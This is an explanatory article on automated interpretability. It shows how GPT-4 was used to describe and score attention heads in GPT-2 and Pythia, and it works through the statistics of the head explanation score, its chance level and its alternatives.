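# Automated explanation scores for attention heads across language model families and sizes

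## Attention heads and automatically scored explanations

Automated interpretability is the use of one AI model to describe the internal parts of another. The numbers in a language model come from training, not from a designer, so nobody knows in advance what a given part does. Researchers first inspected parts one at a time, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. Since 2023, many have used a second language model, which receives examples of a part's behaviour and writes a short description. A score then measures how well the description predicts the part's behaviour on other text. Most of this work concerns neurons, which respond to one position in a text at a time. Much less of it concerns attention heads, which move information between positions, and it is less obvious what a good score for them would be.

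### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The rest of the computation is arithmetic on vectors, which produces a probability for every token that could come next.

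Between its input and output, a transformer has a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Both blocks take in the current vector at each token's position, compute something from it and add the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into its parts and ask how much any one component added to the model's preference for a particular next token.

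Neurons sit in the feed-forward blocks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean a single number. The model multiplies the entries of the residual vector by the neuron's input weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result, the neuron's activation, scales a second fixed vector, the neuron's output weights, and the scaled vector is added to the residual stream. A neuron therefore has one activation per token, and whatever it adds lies along one fixed direction.

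### What a head computes

The attention block moves information from one token's position to another. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" might start with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Each block has several heads, which run in parallel and separately add their results to the residual stream.

Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$. Following Ferrando and colleagues, a head with four trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ computes

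$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

The left-hand formula is the query-key part, which determines how much the head attends to each token. The current token supplies a query vector, and every token up to and including it supplies a key vector. Both vectors have $d_h$ dimensions. The dot product of the query and a key measures how well they match, and the softmax turns these matches into positive weights that sum to 1. The right-hand formula is the value-output part, which determines the head's output. Each token supplies another vector, and the head multiplies each of these by its token's weight and adds up the results.

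Some tokenizers encode "Ralph" as the single token " Ralph" when a space precedes it, but split it into "R" and "alph" otherwise. Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in repairing this split. At "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph", which raises the probability of "alph". As a small example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is " Ralph", " laughed", "R", and $d_h$ is 4.

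| Token | Query-key dot product | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Vector to write (two coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Ralph" | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| " laughed" | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| "R" | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output at "R" is 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or (1.42, 0.58). If the first coordinate stands for "the next token is *alph*", the head has pushed that prediction up. If the vector for " Ralph" were (−2, 0) and everything else, including the attention weights, stayed the same, the output would be (−1.24, 0.58) and the head would push that prediction down.

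This is why the two parts need separate explanations. Anyone can plot and inspect the attention weights, but the vector that a head writes is much harder to interpret. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the value-output part "the opaque half" because nothing in ordinary training makes its coordinates correspond to things with names. Some heads are still simple. Elhage and colleagues judged from the weights that 10 of the 12 heads in a model with a single attention layer were largely copying, meaning that they raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. The division into two parts also affects behaviour. If one head in such a model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay".

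### Explain, predict, compare

The usual procedure for scoring descriptions comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that applied it to neurons. An explainer model writes descriptions of neurons in a subject model, and a scorer model, which Bills and colleagues call the "simulator", uses the descriptions to make predictions. The subject was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the scorer.

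*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. First, for each neuron, GPT-4 receives the five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active. Each token is shown with the neuron's activation, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then writes an explanation, such as "military-related words". In the second step, the scorer receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The third step compares the predictions with the true activations using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose the true activations over five tokens are 0, 8, 0, 0, 2, and the scorer spots "soldiers" but misses "rations", predicting 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The correlation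 is still 0.97, so missing a weak activation lowers the score only slightly.

The score depends heavily on which text excerpts are used. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of five random excerpts and five on which the neuron was highly active. This makes the score less noisy but biases it towards the neuron's strongest responses.

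A high correlation doesn't show whether the described behaviour matters to the model. Testing that requires an intervention such as ablation, which means switching a component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring how the model's output changes. Bills and colleagues built a stricter score on this idea. They ran the subject model twice, replacing the neuron's real activations first with the scorer's predictions and then with the neuron's average activation, and measured how far each replacement shifted the model's next-token probabilities. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first shift to the second. If the predicted activations disturb the output a quarter as much as the average does, the score is 0.75; if they disturb it equally, the score is 0. This method takes a great deal of computation, and according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*,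 Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, having found it a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the "vast majority" scored badly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers than for those in early ones. Even a good score did not establish what a neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that a capital letter comes next or keeping count of sentences, and the description "full stops" would fit both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) later found high error rates among even the most confident of these explanations.

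Scores also fell as the subject model grew; Atkinson and Feucht say they "plummet". OpenAI's tentative guess was that the later layers of larger models are harder to explain. I would be wrong to read too much into the trend, though,

 because the score depends on the explainer as well as the subject: average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and GPT-4's were still worse than those written by people. A low score can mean that a neuron has no short description, or that a 2023 model failed to find it.

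*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) still uses the correlation score, now for the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

### Choosing the number to explain

Automatically scored explanations are far less common for attention heads than for other parts of language models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) tabulates sixteen studies that describe parts of language models, and only two of them cover heads.

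Attention heads are difficult to score partly because the procedure needs a single number to predict. Atkinson and Feucht discuss a related method for "text modules", meaning any function that takes in text and returns one number. A neuron at a given token fits that definition without modification, but a head does not. On a 64-token excerpt, a neuron produces 64 numbers, while a head produces 2,080 attention weights, one for each pair of a token and itself or an earlier token. The head also writes a vector at every position, which adds 49,152 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, where the residual vector has 768 entries.

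Before explaining a head, researchers must choose what to measure. It could be the attention weight between two tokens, how strongly the head's output drives a particular neuron, or how much it raises the probability of a particular next token. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and fail on another. In the "Ralph" example, "attends from a fragment to the full name" predicts the attention weights equally well in both versions, but doesn't indicate that the effect on "alph" has reversed.

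### What a guesser would score

Whichever number the researcher uses as the score, it means little unless we know what a worthless explanation would score. For example, if someone claims to predict the tosses of a fair coin and gets eight out of ten right, 80% looks impressive because someone guessing would get five right on average, a chance level of 50%.

A guesser will not always get exactly five out of ten right. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong calls, 252 have five right, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. This spread of results, calculated by assuming the caller knows nothing, is the null distribution. The p-value is the share of the null distribution at or beyond the observed result. For eight right calls, it is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 0.055, so a pure guesser would do at least this well about one time in eighteen. Many researchers treat p-values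 below 0.05 as statistically significant, and eight out of ten narrowly misses that threshold. The same success rate over a hundred calls has a p-value below one in a billion.

The chance that the caller is guessing depends partly on how plausible foresight was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.055 does not mean that this chance is 5.5%. A small p-value also doesn't show that the caller is any good, because over enough tosses even a 51% success rate becomes significant. If a thousand people guess ten tosses each, about 55 of them will get eight or more right. Similarly, some heads on a list of the best-explained heads in a model may be there by chance.

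No similarly simple formula gives the null distribution for explanation scores, but researchers can approximate it by experiment, for instance by scoring descriptions that belong to other heads. The chance level also depends on the kind of score. Predictions unrelated to a feature have an average correlation of zero with it, however often it is active, so Zhang and Wang seem to be mistaken when they write that random predictions correlate highly with a feature that is active on more than 90% of tokens. Scores that count correct answers do have a high chance level for such a feature, because someone who predicts "active" for every token will be right more than 90% of the time without being able to tell one token from another.

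## How GPT-4 was used to explain heads in GPT-2 and Pythia

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) reduces a head's output to a single number by measuring how strongly it activates a neuron in a later layer, chosen because it promotes one known word. If a head activates the neuron that promotes "go" after some phrases but not others, GPT-4 can try to describe the difference between the two groups of phrases.

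The subject models were GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large (124, 355 and 774 million parameters) and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters). GPT-4 both wrote and scored the explanations. Most of the detailed examples come from GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads (36 layers of 20).

### Neurons that promote one word

The method grew out of a 48-hour hackathon project. In *We Found an Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) studied how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on a word the model has not yet produced. They found a prompt about picking an apple for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", "a" was more likely. They then reran the lemon prompt while restoring activations from the apple prompt, one neuron at a time. Restoring neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered half of the original preference for "an".

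In its last step, GPT-2 takes the dot product of the final residual vector with each token's embedding, and tokens with larger dot products get higher probabilities. The output weights of neuron 892 have an unusually large dot product with the embedding of "an", so the neuron raises the probability of "an" whenever it is active. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was the top prediction more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations.

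Neo and colleagues turned this into a search. Each neuron $i$ has output weights $w^i_{\text{out}}$, each token $t$ in the vocabulary $V$ has an embedding $e^t$, and the neuron's score is

$$s_i = \max_{t \in V}\; w^i_{\text{out}} \cdot e^t .$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, a neuron has output weights (3, 1), and the embeddings of "go" and "as" are (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The neuron's dot product is 7 with "go" and −1 with "as". If no other token had a higher product, this would be a "go" neuron with a score of 7. Neurons with high scores are next-token neurons. In GPT-2 Large, Neo and colleagues took the top 40 from each of the last five layers, 200 in total, because the neuron that best matches a given token is usually in a late layer. In the smaller models, they took the top 20 from the last three or four layers. They only used neurons whose tokens are whole words.

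A neuron with a high score for one token may also promote others. Miller and Neo found that a neuron matched to "though" also promotes "however", but taking the maximum over tokens keeps only the highest-scoring one. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a broader family of neurons, which predict that the next token will, or won't, belong to a particular set. Missing the other tokens is tolerable when explaining heads, because the neuron only has to give the head's output a meaning that a reader can understand, and "promotes *though* and similar words" would still do that.

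### Which heads count as active

Neo and colleagues next looked for text that strongly activates each neuron. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, an open dataset of code, books, academic writing and other sources, through the subject model. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts with the highest peak activation (they also tried 10 and 30).

Some of these prompts are entire news articles, so the researchers removed text from the beginning of each one for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. An article about a new ballpark for Oakland's baseball team was reduced to "while baseball stadiums can come and", with "go" as the next word. They discarded any prompt that was still longer than 100 tokens. Because the 80% rule applies only to the neuron's total activation, a head that depended on the deleted text could stop contributing even when the shortened prompt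 met the threshold.

For each remaining prompt, the head attribution score measures how much a head pushes the neuron towards firing. It is the dot product of the head's output $h$ with the neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in}}$:

$$A = h \cdot w_{\text{in}} .$$

Heads in layers after the neuron's get a score of zero because they cannot affect it. In the "Ralph" example, the head's output was (1.42, 0.58) in one version and (−1.24, 0.58) in the other, with identical attention weights. For a neuron with input weights (0.5, −0.2), the attributions would be 0.59 and −0.74, so the head would excite the neuron in the first version and inhibit it in the second.

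A head is active on a prompt if its attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean over heads. Because this threshold is relative, about 16 of the 720 heads would pass on every prompt if attributions followed a bell curve, however weak their contributions. A head can also go from active to inactive between two prompts because other heads' outputs changed, even if its own did not. The attribution score covers only a head's direct effect on the neuron, so it leaves out any effect the head has through other heads.

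Finally, Neo and colleagues kept only the heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts, or 5 to 15 out of 20, because GPT-4 needs both active and inactive examples to find a contrast. This filter excludes heads that drive the neuron in every context, although some of these may be its most important inputs.

### From "as early as" to a score

Neo and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with neuron 4410 in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large, which promotes "as". For the prompt "come up for a vote as early as", the heads with the highest attributions to this neuron are numbers 519, 397 and 243. They then take head 519 and sort the neuron's prompts by whether the head is active. Four of them are:

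| Prompt | Head 519 |
|---|---|
| "come up for a vote as early as" | active |
| "photos dated as far back as" | active |
| "through a mobile app such as" | inactive |
| "whatever he wants so long as" | inactive |

GPT-4 receives both groups, with instructions to complete a sentence about when the head is active. The instructions explain that the head helps to predict "as" at the end of a document but is active only in some documents. For head 519, GPT-4 answered that the head is active when the prompt contains a phrase referring to an approximate range.

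To test the explanation, Neo and colleagues collect ten new prompts that strongly excite the same neuron, from a separate part of the Pile. GPT-4, now the scorer, sees the explanation and a new prompt, but none of the earlier examples, and answers yes or no to whether the head is active. The illustration has four test prompts: "be seen by as many as", "membership perks, as well as", "internet giants, such as" and "prices start at as little as". Going by the explanation, GPT-4 should answer yes to "as many as" and "as little as" and no to the others. The researchers run the same prompts through GPT-2 to see when head 519 is active, and the head explanation score summarises how often GPT-4's yes answers and no answers were right. They leave out any head that is active on all of its test prompts or on none, since GPT-4 could then be right every time by always giving the same answer.

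"As well as" is the most informative of the four test prompts. The four sorted prompts above also fit a simpler rule, that the head is active when "as" occurs twice. Neo and colleagues describe an "as" head in roughly those terms elsewhere in the paper. The two rules give different predictions for "as well as", which contains "as" twice but doesn't name a range. A set of ten test prompts might include one such case or none, and without one, both explanations would get the same score.

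### Two heads for "number"

Neuron 364 in layer 31 promotes "number", and GPT-4 gave different explanations for two of the heads that activate it. Head 519 is active when the word concerns a ranking, as in "peaked at number one". Head 548 is active for identification, contact or reference numbers, such as "mobile number" and "passport number". A "day" neuron in GPT-2 Medium has a similar pair of heads, one for "one day" in the sense of future hopes and the other for "present-day" and "modern-day". In these cases, the model seems to use separate heads to detect different uses of a word, and these heads then activate the same neuron.

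This is the finding that Neo and colleagues stress most. Earlier research had described heads that copy a word from earlier in the text. Neo and colleagues found that some heads instead respond to a context and help to predict a word that goes with it but has not yet appeared there. They give examples from all five subject models:

| Subject model | Neuron's word | When the head is active, according to GPT-4 | Example |
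|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | together | "Taken together" at the start of a sentence | "in the brain. Taken together" |
| GPT-2 Medium | but | compulsion or lack of alternatives | "have no choice but" |
| GPT-2 Small | then | "if" and "then" statements in shell scripts | "if [ "$?" -eq "0" ] ; then" |
| Pythia 160M | about | a gap in knowledge | "very little is known about" |
| Pythia 1.4B | this | statements of purpose in research | "The aim of this" |

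These are showcase examples, and the average explanation predicted its head's activity far less well.

### How little an explanation covers

GPT-4's explanation "Head 519 is active when the prompt refers to an approximate range" is much narrower than its wording suggests. It describes which short texts, among those that strongly excite the "as" neuron, have an unusually large direct contribution from head 519. It doesn't cover the head's effect on other neurons or its behavior in the vast majority of text, where the "as" neuron is quiet.

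This matters for head 519, which appears in both examples. Its explanation concerns approximate ranges for the "as" neuron and rankings for the "number" neuron. The head may respond to positions on a scale in general, or it may do two unrelated jobs. Neo and colleagues leave open whether one head can work with several next-token neurons. The overlap also may not be real. The diagram for the "as" example includes a head 738, but GPT-2 Large doesn't have that many heads, so some of the diagram's numbers may be only illustrative.

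The restriction to top prompts is a known problem outside language models too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), on evaluating explanations of neurons in vision models, describes a method that addresses it by dividing a neuron's activations into five buckets by strength and explaining each bucket separately. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the highest activations and suggest studying the rest in future work. A head might respond to ranges when the "as" neuron is at full strength and to something else when the neuron is only half active.

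Short prompts also make some heads harder to explain. Some properties of a text, such as its style or subject area, depend on many words rather than any one phrase. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) looks for the origins of such properties in the weights of GPT-2 Small. A head that tracks them would be hard to recognise from a fragment like "through a mobile app such as", and GPT-4 would probably focus on the nearest phrase. Neo and colleagues could not easily use longer prompts, because they found that GPT-4 struggled to write coherent and accurate explanations for them.

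### Repeated phrases

GPT-4 failed on induction heads, even though their behaviour is easy to state. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the head attends from the second B to the C that followed the first, and makes C more likely to come next. The rule should work for any tokens in any position.

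Neo and colleagues found heads that were active only when a phrase occurred twice in the prompt and the neuron's word was due to come next. In their example, the active prompts all end in "there". One repeats "How many minutes are there" and another repeats "accustomed - is there". GPT-4 explained that the document "contains a more complex context or multiple ideas and events". For other heads of this kind, it attributed the activity to the active prompts being longer.

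The active prompts were often longer, but only because of how the researchers had shortened them. Cutting the first occurrence of the phrase would presumably have weakened the neuron's activation too much, so both occurrences had to stay. The test prompts were shortened the same way, so "longer documents" could predict the head's activity fairly well and get a decent score despite being wrong about the cause.

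Neo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 does better when the active prompts have something in common. For example, "peaked at number one" and "debuted at number one" share words and a meaning. Each induction prompt repeats a different phrase, so the prompts share a relation between two parts of the same text, which comparing one text with another won't reveal. Unlike Bills and colleagues in their earlier work on neurons, Neo and colleagues also gave GPT-4 no worked examples. They propose adding some and showing more prompts per neuron, which would cost more. An example of an induction head would very likely fix this failure, but it might not help with other patterns missing from the examples.

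The heads that GPT-4 could not explain were those that copy from earlier tokens. Feldhus and Kopf cite this study for identifying such heads, which nearly reverses its emphasis. A person can describe a copying head in one sentence, so a low score for one reflects GPT-4's limits as an explainer.

The problem may be harder in larger models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the behaviour of heads back to the training samples that influenced them most. The samples for induction heads looked more abstract in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters than in a tiny Pythia model, and included repeated phrase templates, tables of months and values, and fragments of web-page code. This comparison is based on inspecting selected samples, not on a measurement. But if induction heads in larger models respond more to repeated structure than to repeated words, an explainer has fewer surface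 clues in the text.

### The interpretability illusion

An explanation can also be right for one dataset and wrong for another. Researchers studying BERT, an older language model, named this the "interpretability illusion" in 2021. The examples that activate a neuron most may suggest a single simple concept in one dataset and something quite different in another. Any dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so complicated behaviour can look simple.

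Neo and colleagues give two reasons why their method may avoid the illusion. First, a next-token neuron should promote the same word wherever it fires, which makes it more consistent than an ordinary neuron. Second, the prompts come from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. They counted how many of these datasets contributed to the prompts for each of 50 neuron-head pairs. Every pair had at least two and the most common number was four, although 14 pairs had only two or three. They concede that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

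Both reasons apply better to the neuron than to the head. "Number" can be the right word for neuron 364 in every dataset even if head 519 drives it in different contexts in each. The count of datasets also combines active and inactive prompts. Phrases like "peaked at number one" and "debuted at number one" read like music chart histories, and if all the active prompts came from articles about music, "rankings" and "writing about music" would explain the head equally well. New prompts from another part of the Pile would probably show the same association, so they could not distinguish the two explanations. Prompts about football leagues or school rankings might, but Neo and colleagues report no test on text chosen to separate rankings from music.

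## The head explanation score and what guessing would earn

GPT-4's yes-or-no answers don't show how sure it is, and some test prompts are easy to get right. Neo and colleagues give the example of a head that excites an "only" neuron. According to GPT-4's explanation, the head is active when the words before "only" state a purpose, condition or limitation. The explanation also quotes four phrases from the active examples, including "for entertainment purposes only". The test prompt ends in "shown for illustrative purposes only", so GPT-4 could recognise it by matching phrases.

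Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on what GPT-4 answered and what the head really did:

| | Head is active | Head is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers "active" | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| GPT-4 answers "inactive" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The head explanation score combines the four counts:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}+\frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right).$$

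The first fraction is precision, the share of GPT-4's "active" answers that were right. The second is the negative predictive value, the share of its "inactive" answers that were right. The score is 1 if all ten answers are right and 0 if all ten are wrong.

### A formula that doesn't match its description

Neo and colleagues describe the score as the average of the true positive rate, TP/(TP+FN), and the true negative rate, TN/(TN+FP). These rates divide by the column totals of the table above, but the printed formula divides by the row totals. In a medical test, the true positive rate is the share of sick people who test positive, while precision is the share of positive tests that come from sick people. A test for a rare disease can have a very high true positive rate but low precision.

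The standard name for the average of the two rates is balanced accuracy. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call the printed version "inverse balanced accuracy" because swapping the predictions and the true labels turns one into the other. The swap exchanges false positives with false negatives and leaves the true positives and true negatives unchanged.

An invented test for head 519, which seemed to respond to approximate ranges before "as", shows how much this can matter. Suppose the head is active on three of the ten prompts, all of which name a range. Of the seven inactive prompts, three contain "as" twice without naming a range, like "membership perks, as well as". Given the narrow explanation "the prompt refers to a number of people", GPT-4 answers "active" only for "be seen by as many as". Given the broad explanation "the word *as* occurs twice", it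 answers "active" for six prompts.

| | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 1, 0, 2, 7 | 3, 3, 0, 4 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| **Score as printed** | **0.89** | **0.75** |
| True positive rate | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| True negative rate | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | **0.67** | **0.79** |

The two versions rank the explanations differently. Under the printed formula, a single "active" answer gives perfect precision if it is correct, and the two active prompts that GPT-4 missed lower the score only slightly because they are two of its nine "inactive" answers. Balanced accuracy penalizes these misses more because they are two of only three active prompts. The versions give the same score whenever GPT-4 answers "active" exactly as often as the head is active, since the numbers of false positives and false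 negatives are then equal.

Neo and colleagues probably computed the formula as printed, because only that formula needs their rule for undefined terms. Under this rule, if one of the two terms has a zero denominator, the score is the other term. Precision is undefined whenever GPT-4 never answers "active", and the negative predictive value is undefined whenever it never answers "inactive". The true positive and true negative rates are always defined here, because Neo and colleagues left out heads that were active on all of their test prompts or on none.

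This is an inference, and programmers do write safeguards that are never used. The version that Neo and colleagues posted in February 2024, nine months before the conference, has the same formula, description and rule, so the mismatch isn't a late printing error. It could have come from swapping two arguments in the code. scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*, a widely used Python function, takes the true labels first and the predictions second, and it returns inverse balanced accuracy if they are reversed. The calculations below use the printed formula unless they mention balanced accuracy.

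### The chance level

If a head is active on seven of ten prompts, a base rate of 0.7, and the scorer ignores the explanation and places its "active" answers at random, each of those answers has a 70% chance of being correct, so precision averages 0.7. Each "inactive" answer has a 30% chance of being correct, so the negative predictive value averages 0.3. The score is the mean of the two, so it averages 0.5.

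The same holds for any base rate $b$, since the two terms have averages of $b$ and $1-b$. It also doesn't matter how many "active" answers the scorer gives, as long as it gives each answer at least once.

A scorer that always answers "active" is the exception. Its precision is 0.7, but its negative predictive value is zero divided by zero. By the rule, the score is the precision alone, so this scorer earns 0.7 without distinguishing between prompts. Always answering "inactive" would earn 0.3 here, and 0.7 for a head that was active on three prompts. Balanced accuracy would be 0.5 in all these cases, because one rate is 1 and the other is 0.

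The bonus can be even larger. The 25% to 75% filter applied only to the prompts used to write the explanation, so a head could be active on nine of the ten test prompts. Always answering "active" would then score 0.9.

Repeating one answer raises the average score over many heads if GPT-4 tends to repeat whichever answer is more common for each head. If it answered "active" to everything for every head, the average score would be the average base rate, which could be below 0.5. But GPT-4 could plausibly favor the more common answer. For a head that was active on 15 of 20 prompts, GPT-4 is shown many varied active examples and may write an explanation vague enough to fit any text. It would then answer "active" to all ten test prompts. Since the head is probably active on most of those too, the score might be about 0.75, even though the explanation conveys only that the head is often active,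 without indicating when it is active.

Neo and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 gave the same answer ten times, so the size of this effect is unknown. Merely leaning towards "active" would raise the score only slightly. A scorer that answers "active" with 80% probability on each prompt, regardless of the text, gives ten "active" answers in about 11% of tests. At a base rate of 0.7, this raises its average score from 0.5 to 0.52.

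*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) recommends publishing each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. For heads, one such rule would always give the answer that was more common on the original 20 prompts. This rule takes little compute and would be harder to beat than a baseline of 0.5.

### How far luck can go on ten prompts

One head's score can land a long way from the chance level. Take a head that is active on five of ten prompts and a scorer that places five "active" answers at random. There are 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten, all equally likely. The score depends only on how many of the five chosen prompts are active:

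| Correct "active" answers | Score | Ways out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |

A worthless explanation scores at least 0.6 in half of the 252 cases, at least 0.8 in 26 of them (about 10%), and perfectly in one. Among 500 heads with worthless explanations, about 52 would score 0.8 or more, and two would probably get a perfect score.

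Ronald Fisher described the same calculation in 1935, using the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. With four cups of each kind, a guesser sorts all eight correctly one time in 70. In the five-and-five case for heads, a score of 0.8 has a p-value of about 0.10, so only a perfect score would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

When a test has few active prompts or few "active" answers, even a perfect score may be weak evidence for an explanation. If a head is active on one test prompt and GPT-4 answers "active" once, random guessing would get everything right one time in ten. The narrow explanation for head 519 scored 0.89 on the basis of one correct "active" answer, and a random choice would have hit one of the three active prompts 30% of the time. The broad explanation scored only 0.75, but its six "active" answers included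 all three active prompts, which six random answers would do only one time in six. A higher score can therefore be weaker evidence, and readers can't detect this from the scores alone.

Neo and colleagues show one test in detail. The head excites a "way" neuron, and GPT-4's explanation is that it responds to "all the way", meaning a complete path or extent, and not to phrases like "think of it that way". They list eight prompts that GPT-4 classified correctly, three active and five inactive. If those eight are the whole test, someone guessing at random which three were active would get them all right once in 56 attempts on average. That is fairly good evidence if the head was picked in advance, but much weaker evidence if it was picked from hundreds as an example of success. Two of the five inactive prompts are also nearly the same text, "about why things are the way" and "why things are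 the way", so the test provides less evidence than eight distinct prompts would.

Using more test prompts would quickly reduce the chance of a high score from guessing. If half the prompts are active and GPT-4 guesses "active" for half of all the prompts, its chance of scoring at least 0.8 falls from 10% with ten prompts to 1.2% with 20 and 0.02% with 40. These figures assume that the prompts are not near-copies of one another.

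Some later researchers run more trials and set the threshold in advance. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies features of a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In each trial, the scorer must pick the one intruder from five excerpts, so guessing would score 0.2 on average. The study runs 24 to 54 trials per feature and counts a feature as interpretable only if accuracy is at least 0.5. Even with 24 trials, a guesser would reach that accuracy at most one time in a thousand. Under a looser test, p < 0.05, 61 of the 141 features pass, whereas about seven would pass by luck if the scorer were guessing on all of them.

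Averages over many heads vary much less than single scores. In the five-and-five case, a guesser's score on one head has a standard deviation of 0.17, while its average over 100 unrelated heads has a standard deviation of 0.017. Ten prompts per head can therefore be enough to show that explanations beat guessing on average, but not which ones do.

### Balanced accuracy and correlation

Balanced accuracy would have made the scores easier to read, because its chance level is exactly 0.5 for every head, whatever the base rate and even if the scorer always gives the same answer. scikit-learn can also rescale it so that random answers average 0 and perfect answers still score 1. For two classes, the rescaled score is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which is known as informedness.

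*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains informedness with three students who haven't prepared for a yes-or-no exam. One copies 25% of the answers from the professor's desk, another copies 50% and the third copies 75%, and each guesses the rest. Their informedness is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, no matter how many of the correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes".

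Unlike balanced accuracy, the printed head score depends on how many of the correct answers are "yes". Suppose a student copies half the correct answers and guesses "yes" and "no" equally often on the rest. If half of the correct answers are "yes", the printed score and the balanced accuracy are both 0.75 on average over a long exam. If 90% are "yes", balanced accuracy stays at 0.75 but the printed score drops to 0.61, although the student knows the same amount. At 75%, the edge of the range that Neo and colleagues used to select heads, the printed score is 0.70. The distortion is therefore probably modest for most of their heads, but two heads with different base rates can have the same printed score even if one has a better explanation.

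Correlation is the other obvious candidate. The coefficient that Bills and colleagues used for neurons also works when predictions and activity are only 0 or 1, where it goes by the name of the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Its chance level is 0, and its denominator contains both the row totals and the column totals. For a scorer that does better than chance, it equals the geometric mean of informedness and its counterpart for the printed score (twice that score minus 1). In the head 519 example, it is 0.51 for the narrow explanation and 0.53 for the broad one. These nearly equal values seem fair because the two explanations are wrong in opposite directions.

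Chicco and colleagues prefer correlation for most purposes because it is high only when precision, negative predictive value and both rates are all high. But for measuring how close a set of answers is to guessing, they find that only informedness and balanced accuracy are undistorted. For example, the student who copied half of an exam with 90% "yes" answers would have a correlation of only 0.33.

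In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, balanced accuracy scored over-general explanations too highly, while correlation penalised both over-general and over-specific ones. The inflated scores arise mainly for units that are active on less than about a tenth of the examples, and few of the heads here should be active that rarely on their test prompts. Balanced accuracy is therefore the better choice for testing whether explanations do better than guessing, though correlation is more useful for choosing between two explanations of the same head.

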